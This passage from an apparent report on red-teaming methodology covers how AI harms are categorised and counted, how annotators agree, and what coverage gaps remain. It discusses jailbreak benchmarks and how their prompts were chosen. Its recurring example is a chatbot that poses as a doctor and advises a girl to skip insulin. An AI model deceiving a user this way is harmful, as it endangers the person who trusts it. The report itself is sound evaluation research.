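The group also wanted each prompt to meet the criteria for exactly one category, to avoid double counting and make the tests more diagnostic. As a result, some realistic combinations went untested. The group notes that much of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons involves terrorism, but its prompts for that category didn't involve terrorists. Leaving such combinations out of the prompts does more damage than applying a priority rule to finished transcripts, which an analyst can relabel later.

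*PReMind* (2026) tests the safety advice that AI systems give about visible hazards. It sorts 384 requests about acute dangers into five groups, including 98 about a person who has collapsed. Another 20 involve both a collapsed person and a second threat, and the benchmark files them under the second threat. This priority rule may suit first aid, because a rescuer who ignores a live wire can become another casualty. But it means that the count of 98 leaves out 20 of the 118 requests involving a collapsed person.

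A team can instead ask annotators to choose a primary label case by case. In the ATBench agent benchmark, Li and colleagues tell annotators to choose the label most central to the main causal chain, which they say helps keep results by category stable. For the insulin reply, that label is probably medical advice, since skipping insulin is what injures the girl. But she might have ignored the advice if the chatbot had not claimed to be a doctor, so impersonation is also a reasonable choice.

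When Li's group had people check all 1,000 records, the reviewers changed only five verdicts of safe or unsafe. They made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, affecting 129 of the unsafe records, or about a quarter of them. Overlap may not explain all of these corrections, but choosing the primary label was evidently harder than judging whether a record was safe. In the example of 100 failures, annotators free to choose a primary label could assign anywhere from 30 to 70 of them to hate, so a change in that number between two reports might reflect only a change of annotators.

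### Multiple labels

The BeaverTails dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which several red teams have reused, allows any number of its 14 harm labels on each question-answer pair. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A pair with several labels therefore counts only once in the total number of unsafe pairs, although the category percentages can add up to more than 100.

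Their labels for hate speech and for discrimination had a correlation of 0.408. They also found a notable correlation between "violence, aiding and abetting, incitement" and "non-violent unethical behavior", although the names seem to contradict each other. The first label also covers detailed help with crimes that require no force, so an answer explaining how to commit such a crime can receive both labels. A clearer name would have removed the apparent contradiction, but the categories would still overlap.

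Correlation is an awkward measure of overlap, because it depends on how many responses have neither label. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the correlation between hate and harassment is 0.54. Among the 100 violations, it is −0.43, because every response without one label must have the other. The share of hateful responses that are also harassment is easier to interpret, and it is 57% in both cases.

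In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much single labels leave out. They had ten experts label 15,063 prompts and responses with every relevant category from a list of 15, and kept the labels that a majority chose. This produced 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 per item. In one example, a request for help exploiting minors in illegal financial schemes had only the label "illegal activity". A classifier trained on such labels may miss that the request also concerns child exploitation. If it does apply both labels, a test based on single labels will count the correct second label as an error. A red team that uses a classifier as its judge could have either problem.

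More labels are not always better, however. Kou and colleagues give three labels to the example of someone who hates a neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught: hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraud or deception. The last label seems doubtful, since wanting to escape punishment is not fraud. Full labelling is also expensive, so they kept only one label for each of the 88,762 items in their training data.

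The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies multiple labels to real-world harm. It covers 1,600 reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model rates each incident in 13 harm categories, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can cause several types of harm, so the category counts overlap, as the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. The tracker's timeline also has a view that avoids double counting by including each incident once, at its highest severity in any category.

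Multiple labels let researchers measure how often harms occur together. In an older view of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The increase could mean that harms became more likely to occur together, or only that people reported more incidents of every kind. The count also depends on imperfect severity ratings. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give.

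### Merging categories

If annotators cannot tell two categories apart, a team can combine them. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes two Twitter datasets whose creators did this. One group analysed how its classes overlapped and settled on four: abusive, hateful, spam and normal. The other reduced many categories to harassment and non-harassment.

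Merging hate and harassment into one category gives a total that doesn't depend on how annotators divide failures between the two. But the total can hide a change in the mix, since it might stay the same if hate disappeared and harassment doubled. The team should therefore keep the original labels so that it can separate the categories again if someone later needs the detail.

Some merged categories are useful only for the study that created them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) combined hate with discrimination from BeaverTails, a natural pairing, but it also combined sexual content with drugs and weapons. The researchers needed groups of prompts that differed from the category they had chosen as normal, and these mergers provided them. A developer deciding which safeguard to repair would learn little from a single failure rate for sexual content, drugs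 and weapons.

Merging overlapping categories does not help when they are based on different principles. A category combining medical advice, harm to minors and impersonation would include both an adult's question about cough syrup and a chatbot posing as a bank clerk, so its failure rate would not measure any recognisable problem.

### Defect or accurate record

Many of the objections to overlapping categories are practical. If "insult" and "obscene" apply to nearly the same comments, a red team that gives each its own quota of tests may test one weakness twice and have less effort left for others. Annotators also have more work, because 14 independent labels require 14 decisions about each response, and a tired annotator may stop after finding one label that fits.

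Some harms, however, are compound, and forcing them into one category discards information. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded system degradation in 411 of their 547 incidents, data loss in 170 and security breaches in 101. That makes 682 impacts, so allowing only one per incident would have deleted at least 135 of them. Someone studying data loss could then have missed many cases because the system had also slowed down or crashed.

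A useful test is to change one fact about a case and see which labels still apply. If the girl were forty, the reply would still be dangerous medical advice from a false doctor. If the chatbot had not claimed to be a doctor, the reply would still be dangerous advice to a minor. Each label records a separate fact, so the overlap is worth keeping. But in RabakBench, removing the violence from an example of severe hate would often remove both labels, because the definition of one refers to the other. Counting them as two independent findings would exaggerate how much had gone wrong.

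By this test, insults and obscenities are distinct concepts, even though the two usually appear together in the Wikipedia comments. Someone can insult a person by calling them stupid, which isn't obscene, or swear at a printer without insulting anyone. A red team that cares about the difference would have to write prompts for each alone, since more examples of people swearing at each other would not reveal it.

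Developers also have a legitimate reason to want one category per failure, since somebody has to be responsible for fixing it. But a team can assign an owner without deleting the other labels. The engineer in charge of medical safeguards could handle the insulin reply, and the child-safety team would still find it when searching for failures involving users under 18.

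## Harms that fit no category

A failure that fits several categories at least appears somewhere in a red team's results. A failure that fits none may not appear at all. The insulin reply could go missing in four ways:

| Problem | What happened | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded harm | The team knew about medical advice but decided not to test it | A different decision about scope |
| Thin category | The list includes medical advice, but the team wrote only three prompts for it | More prompts |
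| Catch-all label | A tester obtained the reply, and the judge filed it under "other" | Rereading the transcripts |
| Unforeseen harm | Nobody imagined that a chatbot might pose as a doctor | New ideas, or reports from users |

In each case the results would show no failures for medical advice. A reader could not tell which problem had occurred, or whether the chatbot was simply safe.

### Exclusions and thin categories

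The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 leaves out specialized advice, so it does not cover the insulin case. Maple and colleagues explain that their standard accepts such advice if it carries a disclaimer, so a jailbreak in this category could only remove the disclaimer. They saw little use in measuring that, because anyone who uses a jailbreak is already disregarding such warnings.

This is reasonable for an adult who tricks the chatbot into giving a blunt answer, but it assumes that whoever writes the jailbreak is also the person who needs the warning. Someone could post a prompt online that turns a chatbot into a "free doctor", and the girl could paste it in without knowing that it removes the warning. The argument also depends on the harm criterion. If the standard required medical advice to be accurate, a jailbreak that produced false advice would matter a great deal. To close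 this gap, MLCommons would therefore have to change the disclaimer rule as well as add prompts.

The ordinary AILuminate benchmark still covers specialized advice, so the exclusion mainly affects buyers who read only the jailbreak results. The jailbreak benchmark also tests only single text messages and leaves out closed models, partly because their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. MLCommons ran twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because its automated judge could not handle the other one. It dropped that attack after testing, so the transcripts exist and a better judge could still score them.

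A thinly covered category is harder to notice than a missing one because it still appears on the list. The rules for choosing prompts can unintentionally reduce coverage of part of a category. For the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues tested about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on twelve systems. They kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely, and ranked them by how many systems answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the top 75 for each hazard, favouring short, direct prompts with a clear hazardous objective.

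This makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds, since a jailbreak can only weaken a safeguard that works. But it gives low priority to prompts that most systems already answer badly, and to questions that don't look dangerous. A teenager who asks whether she can skip her insulin has no hazardous objective, so her question would probably have failed the reviewers' test even if the benchmark had included specialized advice.

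A team may notice that a category is thin and still fail to fill it. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added 512 unsafe examples to the training data for a safety monitor, 184 of them aimed at under-represented categories, yet environmental harm remained "essentially uncovered". A team can at least show such gaps by printing the number of attempts beside every category, including those with none.

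### What collects in "other"

The sociologists Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. The most familiar label for them is "other". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists more, including "not stated", "don't know", "response unidentifiable" and "incoherent". She points out that one label can cover very different situations. A survey response marked "incoherent" might come from someone who has Alzheimer's disease, speaks a minority language, or is tired of surveys.

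A red team's "other" category could hold a Hindi reply that the judge could not read, a transcript that broke off halfway, and a new kind of harm. The first needs a translator, the second needs another attempt, and the third needs a new category. Separate codes for "could not judge", "incomplete" and "harmful but not listed" would take almost no work to add, and the team could use them to decide which transcripts to read first.

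Rules that keep a list short tend to put rare cases into the residual category, even when those cases are important. The official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand gives an occupation its own entry only if enough people do it, and puts the rest into 77 categories labelled "not elsewhere classified". Star observes that this rule makes "prime minister" a residual occupation. A similar rule for diseases would put rare cases of bubonic plague into a residual category.

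Star's main example is the early history of AIDS. In the late 1970s, doctors in San Francisco began to see Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer previously found mainly in elderly men, in younger, otherwise healthy men. Most of the patients seemed to be gay, and one early name for the condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". That category left out people who had caught the disease from blood transfusions or while working in health care, and Star writes that their cases remained unclassified for several years.

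A red team can make the same mistake when it names a new harm after the first examples it finds. If the first false doctors all gave advice about insulin, the team might create a category for "dangerous insulin advice". A false doctor who told a patient to stop taking heart medicine would then still fall under "other".

Star also thinks that people mostly use residual categories to get unusual cases out of the way of their main work, and she compares these categories to a kitchen junk drawer. Seismologists may record an odd reading as an instrument error until such readings accumulate and someone notices a pattern. If a red team's "other" category contains 1% of failures, it hardly affects the overall failure rate, but a team searching for rare and serious failures should look there first. Someone should read its contents regularly, and one grave case should be enough to open a new category.

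Removing "other" from the list does not solve the problem, because the harms that don't fit then go into a named category. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected risks from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside AI models. They first sorted these risks with a taxonomy from Google DeepMind that has no category for a model simply working badly. They put the risks that did not fit under "representation and toxicity", which grew to over 62% of the total. When they used a second taxonomy that did have a category for failures and limitations, 37% of the risks went there and 44% went under "discrimination and toxicity". An "other" category would have been less misleading than the first result, which on its own made developers seem much more preoccupied with toxic content than they were.

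### Catch-all reasons on online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for their moderation decisions on a standard form. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement covering the facts, any use of automation, and the law or platform rule that the content broke. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which the EU set up in September 2023, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that a platform that fails to do so risks investigation and penalties.

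*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that over 99.8% of the statements cite the platform's own terms and conditions instead of a law. Some of the content restricted under those terms may still have been illegal, because terms and conditions usually forbid illegal content too, and a platform that relies on them need not decide whether a post broke the law in a particular country. A researcher who counted only the statements citing a law would therefore badly underestimate how much illegal content platforms remove.

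The form also asks what kind of violation occurred. When Ranucci and colleagues used language models to match platforms' written rules to the database's categories, 21.4% of the assignments went to one catch-all category. These assignments seem to cover rules, not moderation decisions, so the figure does not show that platforms put a fifth of removed posts in that category. The models often assigned a rule to both the catch-all and a more specific category, which suggests that they did not use the catch-all only for rules that fit nowhere else.

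Ranucci and colleagues partly blame the design of the form. They recommend different forms for different types of service, more compulsory fields, and categories drawn from the language of platforms' own rules. Platforms' habits probably matter too. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, notes that studies of the database have found that platforms differ greatly in what they submit. A high catch-all share may therefore reflect how a company fills in forms rather than what its users post.

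Red-team judges are similarly tempted to choose "other" because it is quick and hard to get wrong. A team could discourage this by requiring a one-sentence description whenever a judge uses it. Those descriptions would also supply wording for new categories.

### Testing without a list

A team might avoid these problems by giving testers no list and letting them attack however they like. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide some evidence on whether this works. They compared conversations from their STAR exercise, which used randomly generated instructions, with conversations from two exercises that gave testers more freedom, one by Anthropic, published in 2022, and the other a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. They also included real conversations from 2023 in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable.

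The researchers converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and had a program sort the conversations into 20 clusters. People then read the clusters and named them. One cluster consisted of advice and recommendations:

| Source | Conversations | In the advice cluster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | 954 | 30.1% |
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 20 | 0.5% |
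| DEF CON | 3,883 | 16 | 0.4% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 52 | 1.3% |

The testers with more freedom concentrated on other things. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of Anthropic's conversations but 0.4% of the flagged ones. At DEF CON, a quarter of the conversations fell into two clusters concerned mainly with passwords and personal data, compared with 3% of the flagged ones. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that rewarding testers for easily identified harms can strengthen their drift towards familiar attacks. Testers without a written list of harms in effect rely on their own ideas of what to test, and many of them seem to have had similar ideas.

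The STAR paper concludes that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. Its evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment's, because the exercises it compares had different models, testers and aims. STAR's structured instructions hardly reached the advice cluster either, since they directed testers towards particular rules, such as those on hate speech and stereotypes.

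The table also makes the gap look larger than it is. A separate cluster on medicine and wellness contained about 4% of the flagged user conversations, 4% of Anthropic's and DEF CON's, and 14% of STAR's. The insulin question would probably belong in that cluster, so the study gives no reason to think that red teams neglect medicine. Two other clusters have advice or recommendations in their names. Together, the four clusters contain 38% of the flagged conversations, 10% of Anthropic's, 12% of DEF CON's and 22% of STAR's. The flagged share is then about two to four times the others, compared with at least 20 times in the table.

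Not every flagged conversation is a harm. Some users may have been complaining about a dull restaurant recommendation, and 347 of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster made up largely of refusals. Serious harms can also go unflagged. For example, a girl who believes she is talking to a doctor has no reason to complain. The clusters depend on the embedding, which may respond to differences in style between real users and testers. Some differences also come from what users and testers could do with the product. A cluster on software and image analysis held 426 flagged conversations but no more than 11 from any red team, and STAR's testers could not upload documents.

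Even so, Weidinger and colleagues found that none of the three exercises fully overlapped with the failures users had flagged. Open-ended testing can reveal an unlisted harm, but whether it does depends on who the testers are and what they think to try. A team could improve its chances by recruiting people it wouldn't usually recruit, such as diabetes nurses and parents of teenagers, and by basing some of its briefs on user complaints. It would still need a judge that can recognise the harms testers find, and a moderation classifier with no category for misinformation might fail to do so.

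### What different groups notice

Developers, researchers and journalists each notice different harms, so comparing their lists can reveal gaps in any one of them. Rao and colleagues compared 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and the AI Incident Database held 869 incidents at the time, mostly from news reports. The developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxicity (44%) and about failures and limitations of the model (37%). These categories covered 27% and 24% of the incidents. The other five categories were:

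| Category | Model cards | Research | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both give too little attention to malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the incidents. The criticism of developers seems well supported for malicious use, where their share is less than a fifth of the share in the incidents. The criticism of researchers is weaker, because a framework can cover all fraud with one entry, while the database adds an entry for each new case. That difference in counting could easily explain a gap between 17% and 22%.

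About 96% of the risk sections in model cards were exact copies of others, and the comparison included these copies. The developers' figures, such as the 44% for discrimination and toxicity, therefore depend partly on which model cards people chose to copy.

Incident reports are also a skewed standard. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AI Incident Database relies on journalists and so overrepresents events that attract attention. She adds that some harms, such as the gradual effect of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely take the form of an incident. A low share of incidents is therefore a poor reason to drop a category. But if a category is prominent in any of the three collections, its absence from a red team's taxonomy deserves an explanation.

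Some unforeseen harms would not appear in a transcript however widely a red team searched. Hoffmann describes "integration harm", in which a system does its job and nobody misuses it, but its effect on the surroundings causes damage. The Chicago police used a gunfire detection system that led them to send officers out about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. Testers looking for missed gunshots or false alarms would not have discovered this, because the harm came from the officers' workload. A hospital's chatbot could answer every question correctly and still endanger patients if the hospital closed its nurses' telephone line to pay for it. For such harms, Hoffmann recommends impact assessments, in which the organisation studies the setting and consults the people affected before deploying the system.

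### Estimating what remains unseen

No test can reveal exactly what a red team has missed, but the pattern of its findings gives a clue. If nearly every new failure resembles an earlier one, the search has probably found most of what it is able to find. If new kinds keep turning up, there are probably more to come. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is roughly

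f₁ / N,

where N is the number of findings so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a red team has obtained 50 dangerous replies from a medical chatbot:

| Kind of failure | Times found |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 20 |
| Missed interaction between medicines | 14 |
| False claim to be a doctor | 8 |
| Dismissal of a serious symptom | 4 |
| Advice to skip insulin | 1 |
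| Confusion of two medicines with similar names | 1 |
| Wrong advice about eating before surgery | 1 |
| Invented emergency number | 1 |

Four kinds have appeared only once in the 50 findings, so the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 4/50, or 8%. The method treats a finding picked at random from the 50 as if it were the next one. In four cases out of 50, its kind does not appear among the other 49.

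The 8% is a share of future findings, not of kinds of failure, so it could come from one fairly common unseen kind or from dozens that are each very rare. It also isn't a rate per attempt. If the 50 findings came from 1,000 attempts, the team should expect a new kind about once every 250 attempts. All these figures are rough because they are based on only four kinds seen once.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the team groups its findings:

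| Grouping of the same 50 findings | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The eight kinds above | 4 | 8% |
| Two broad kinds: false medical information and impersonation | 0 | 0% |
| The four most common kinds, with the rest in "other" | 0 | 0% |
| The eight kinds, divided further by medicine and language | 30 (say) | 60% |

None of these groupings is wrong, but the estimate measures something different under each. A team that sorts its findings into two broad kinds can expect more of the same two, while a team that divides them by medicine and language can expect many combinations it has not yet seen. An "other" category damages the estimate most, because it combines the rare findings on which the estimate depends. Teams using the method should therefore describe each unusual finding separately before filing it under a catch-all.

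The method also assumes that the next finding will come from the same source as the earlier ones. If the team has tested only in English, the 8% doesn't apply to testing in Hindi. If testers copy one another's successful prompts, a kind that one person discovered by luck may appear ten times, and the estimate will be too low. If the team deletes duplicates or pays only for the first report of each kind, every kind will appear once and the estimate will be 100%, however thorough the search was. An archive that keeps one prompt per cell, like the original Rainbow Teaming archive, has the same problem if each cell counts as a kind.

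Finally, the estimate can include only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge passes any medical advice that comes with a disclaimer, the estimate could fall towards zero over another 10,000 attempts even while the model poses as a doctor and tells patients to skip their insulin, so long as it adds a disclaimer.

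## How consistently people label harmful content

Every count of failures depends on someone deciding which responses are harmful, so when people disagree, the count depends partly on who did the labelling. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people give the same item the same label. Most of the evidence about agreement on harm comes from people labelling social media posts, but librarians began studying the same problem in indexing in the 1950s.

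### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when harm is rare, because two annotators who labeled everything harmless without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Suppose two annotators do read the same 1,000 responses. Both label the same 10 harmful, each labels 10 more harmful that the other labels harmless, and both label the remaining 970 harmless. They agree on 98% of the responses, but each agrees with only half of the other's 20 harmful labels.

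Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each annotator had given out the same number of each label at random. Here each annotator marks 2% of responses as harmful and passes 98%, so p_e = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. If harmful and harmless responses were equally common, chance would produce only 50% agreement, and the same 98% would give a kappa of 0.96.

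| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark as harmful | 10 | 490 |
| Only one marks as harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Both pass | 970 | 490 |
| Percentage agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative if people disagree systematically. It can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. In the example with rare harm, alpha is also about 0.49. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends a minimum of 0.80 for content analysis, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for items that each have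 the same number of annotators.

These statistics depend on how common harmful content is, as well as on the annotators' skill. Suppose two people each catch 90% of personal attacks and wrongly flag 2% of harmless comments, with independent mistakes. If 17% of the comments are attacks, their kappa would be 0.78. If 1% are attacks, it would be 0.27, even though their percentage agreement would rise from 94% to 96%. A kappa from a collection with a lot of harmful content therefore cannot be compared directly with one from everyday conversations. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by printing the counts, as in the table above, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

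### Definitions and the wording of questions

People may disagree about what counts as hate speech even when they know how it is defined. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this with German tweets about the refugee crisis. They collected 541 tweets with hashtags that could be used as insults, and two of six researchers labelled each one. The researchers knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their alpha was only 0.38.

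The team then asked 56 internet users to label 20 tweets each. A randomly chosen group saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the others used their own understanding. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it, but it did affect people's opinions. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group, and they almost always gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it.

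This is evidence against one short definition, tested on 20 tweets. Twitter's rule prohibited attacks on people because of their ethnicity or religion but didn't specify whether a sentence like "the refugees will live off our money" is an attack. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, describes similar difficulty separating hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy. A definition that settled such cases might do better, and Ross and colleagues planned to write clearer criteria.

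Still, the share of people who called a tweet hate speech was very similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.895 across the 20 tweets. A group of 25 or more can therefore rank tweets consistently even if its members often disagree with each other. But most projects can afford only a few annotators per item.

For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took more care over the wording of the question, testing several versions on 1,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and keeping the one that produced the most agreement. Crowdworkers who had passed a ten-question test then judged whether 115,737 comments contained a personal attack, with at least ten people judging each comment. Alpha was 0.45, higher than in the German study but still far below Krippendorff's minimum. The majority of a comment's annotators saw an attack in 0.9% of a random sample of comments, and in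 16.9% of comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others.

Choosing a question because people agree on the answer risks measuring something other than harm. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on whether a comment contains a particular swear word, but a test based on that word would miss every polite attack. AILuminate's old disclaimer rule had this weakness, because annotators could easily agree that the insulin reply included a disclaimer and all pass the reply.

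### Who does the labelling

People disagree about some content no matter how clear the question is, because they have different experiences and values. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them. This result overstates the disagreement over ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately included many comments of a kind that had divided people in a pilot study.

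They then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds that a participant would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant:

| Characteristic | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Religion very important (compared with not important) | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 |
| Parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 (compared with 35–44) | 1.24 |
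| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content online | 0.78 |

If a non-religious participant rated 30% of comments as toxic, an otherwise similar participant for whom religion was very important would rate about 44% as toxic. People who had witnessed abuse had lower odds of rating a comment as toxic, possibly because they had become desensitised, which is a concern for any team whose annotators read abuse all day.

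Conservatives and liberals had almost the same odds in this study. That seems to conflict with *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five contained swearing but no insult to any group, and five were harmless remarks in African American English, a dialect that automatic filters often wrongly flag. Conservatives rated the racist posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44), but tended to rate the posts in African American English as more offensive. Kumar's study averaged over many kinds of comment, which could conceal such opposite tendencies.

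Ratings varied more with participants' beliefs than with their race. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the racist posts as markedly less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of these posts 3.85 out of 5, and white participants rated it 3.59. The link with racist beliefs appeared again in a second group of 173 people, who rated 571 posts. A racially balanced group of annotators may therefore still have an unbalanced range of views.

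These disagreements need a different response from those caused by ignorance. If a layperson passes the insulin reply and a diabetes nurse fails it, the layperson has made a mistake that training could correct. When two people disagree about whether a joke is racist, more training may only teach one of them to apply the other's view. The team then has to decide whose judgement its harm criterion should follow, and say so in its report.

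### What a majority vote leaves out

Most dataset creators settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote and treat the result as the truth. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured the disagreement this conceals. Its main example was a collection of 1.8 million online comments, each judged toxic or not by four to ten annotators.

The researchers first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips. In about 100,000 cases, the same person had labelled the same comment more than once. When 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29% of the time. The researchers used such figures to estimate how many annotators held a stable opinion on each side. For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, for example, the researchers estimated that 54% of the labels were stable judgements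 of "toxic", 28% were stable judgements of "not toxic", and 18% were slips or passing moods.

The researchers then imagined a classifier that always gave the majority's label, which would score perfectly on an ordinary test. Measured against individual annotators' stable opinions, its precision was 0.77, so about a quarter of the opinions on comments it flagged were "not toxic". Its recall was 0.49, so it missed about half of the cases where an annotator considered a comment toxic, because the majority had outvoted that annotator. A real classifier's score on a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell similarly, from 0.97 to 0.73.

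The adjustment made much less difference for tasks on which people mostly agree. The perfect classifier was still 99.7% accurate at choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91% accurate at naming the object in a picture. The low scores for toxicity therefore come mainly from disagreement among people, and a better classifier could not remove them.

A majority vote works for a developer who only wants to know what most people think. It is riskier in a search for rare harms, because the outvoted person may be the only one who understood the danger. If a nurse fails the insulin reply and four laypeople pass it, a majority vote will record the reply as safe. Keeping each annotator's label requires no extra labeling and may improve a classifier. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the share of annotators who saw an attack predicted the majority's verdict better than those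 trained on the verdict alone.

### Language models as annotators

Human annotators in recent work have reached similar levels of agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets from several countries as hate, offensive or neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. Language models now do much of the labelling, which is a larger change.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with people's on text written by language models. The labels matched on 86.4% of 7,838 older samples and 87.6% of 900 new ones. In the older samples, the model labeled 748 texts as hateful that people had labeled as not hateful, and the reverse happened with 270 texts. Despite the high overall agreement, the model would have reported more hate than the human annotators if it had been used as a judge.

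Whether 86% is good depends on how often people would have matched one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* proposes adding the model to a group of human annotators and recalculating alpha. If alpha does not fall, the model agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) recruited 55 people to label 100 examples, to provide a human standard for 17 models. But where people hardly agree, a model can meet this standard with poor labels. For example, if alpha is 0.2 both before and after the model is added, that is no reason to trust the model's labels or the people's.

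A model may label the same content differently each time it is run. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) had several models assess three times whether claims in hateful and other posts were worth checking. In the least stable case, a model gave the same label all three times for only 71% of the claims. Running a model repeatedly can expose this instability, but it won't expose an error the model makes every time, such as consistently misreading the insulin reply.

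Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested whether models' labels agree more with some groups of people than with others. They had three models, all since superseded, label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The annotators' gender, race and education made little difference to how often a model agreed with them, and which groups it agreed with more varied between datasets. How much the annotators disagreed with one another had a far larger effect. This is partly arithmetic, because if five people split three to two, no label can match more than three of them.

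Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. Their data don't fully support this conclusion because they did not include the annotators' beliefs. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective, an older Google toxicity classifier, gave racist posts scores closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. Newer models may not do this, but a comparison based only on gender, race and education would not reveal it if they did.

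### The librarians' record

An indexer reads a document and chooses terms from a fixed vocabulary so that others can find it. Leonard (1977), in *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975*, reviewed two decades of research on whether different indexers choose the same terms. Because each document usually receives several terms, these studies often use a measure attributed to Hooper:

C = T / (A + B − T),

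where A and B are the numbers of terms that two indexers assign and T is the number they have in common. If one assigns three terms, the other assigns four, and they share two, their consistency is 2/5, or 40%.

*Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) reports that measurements of consistency between indexers since the 1960s range from about 10% to 60%. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva consider inconsistency an inherent feature of indexing. Some of this range comes from the way researchers count. *Indexing Consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) compared the terms that two agricultural agencies had assigned to the same articles from the same vocabulary. It found consistency of 24% for one journal and 45% for another, using the formula 2T / (A + B), where T is the number of terms the agencies had in common and A and B are the numbers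 each assigned. Hooper's measure, applied to the average numbers of terms in that study, would give about 13% and 29%. *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment* (Iivonen, 1990) also found clear differences depending on whether terms, concepts or aspects of a subject were compared.

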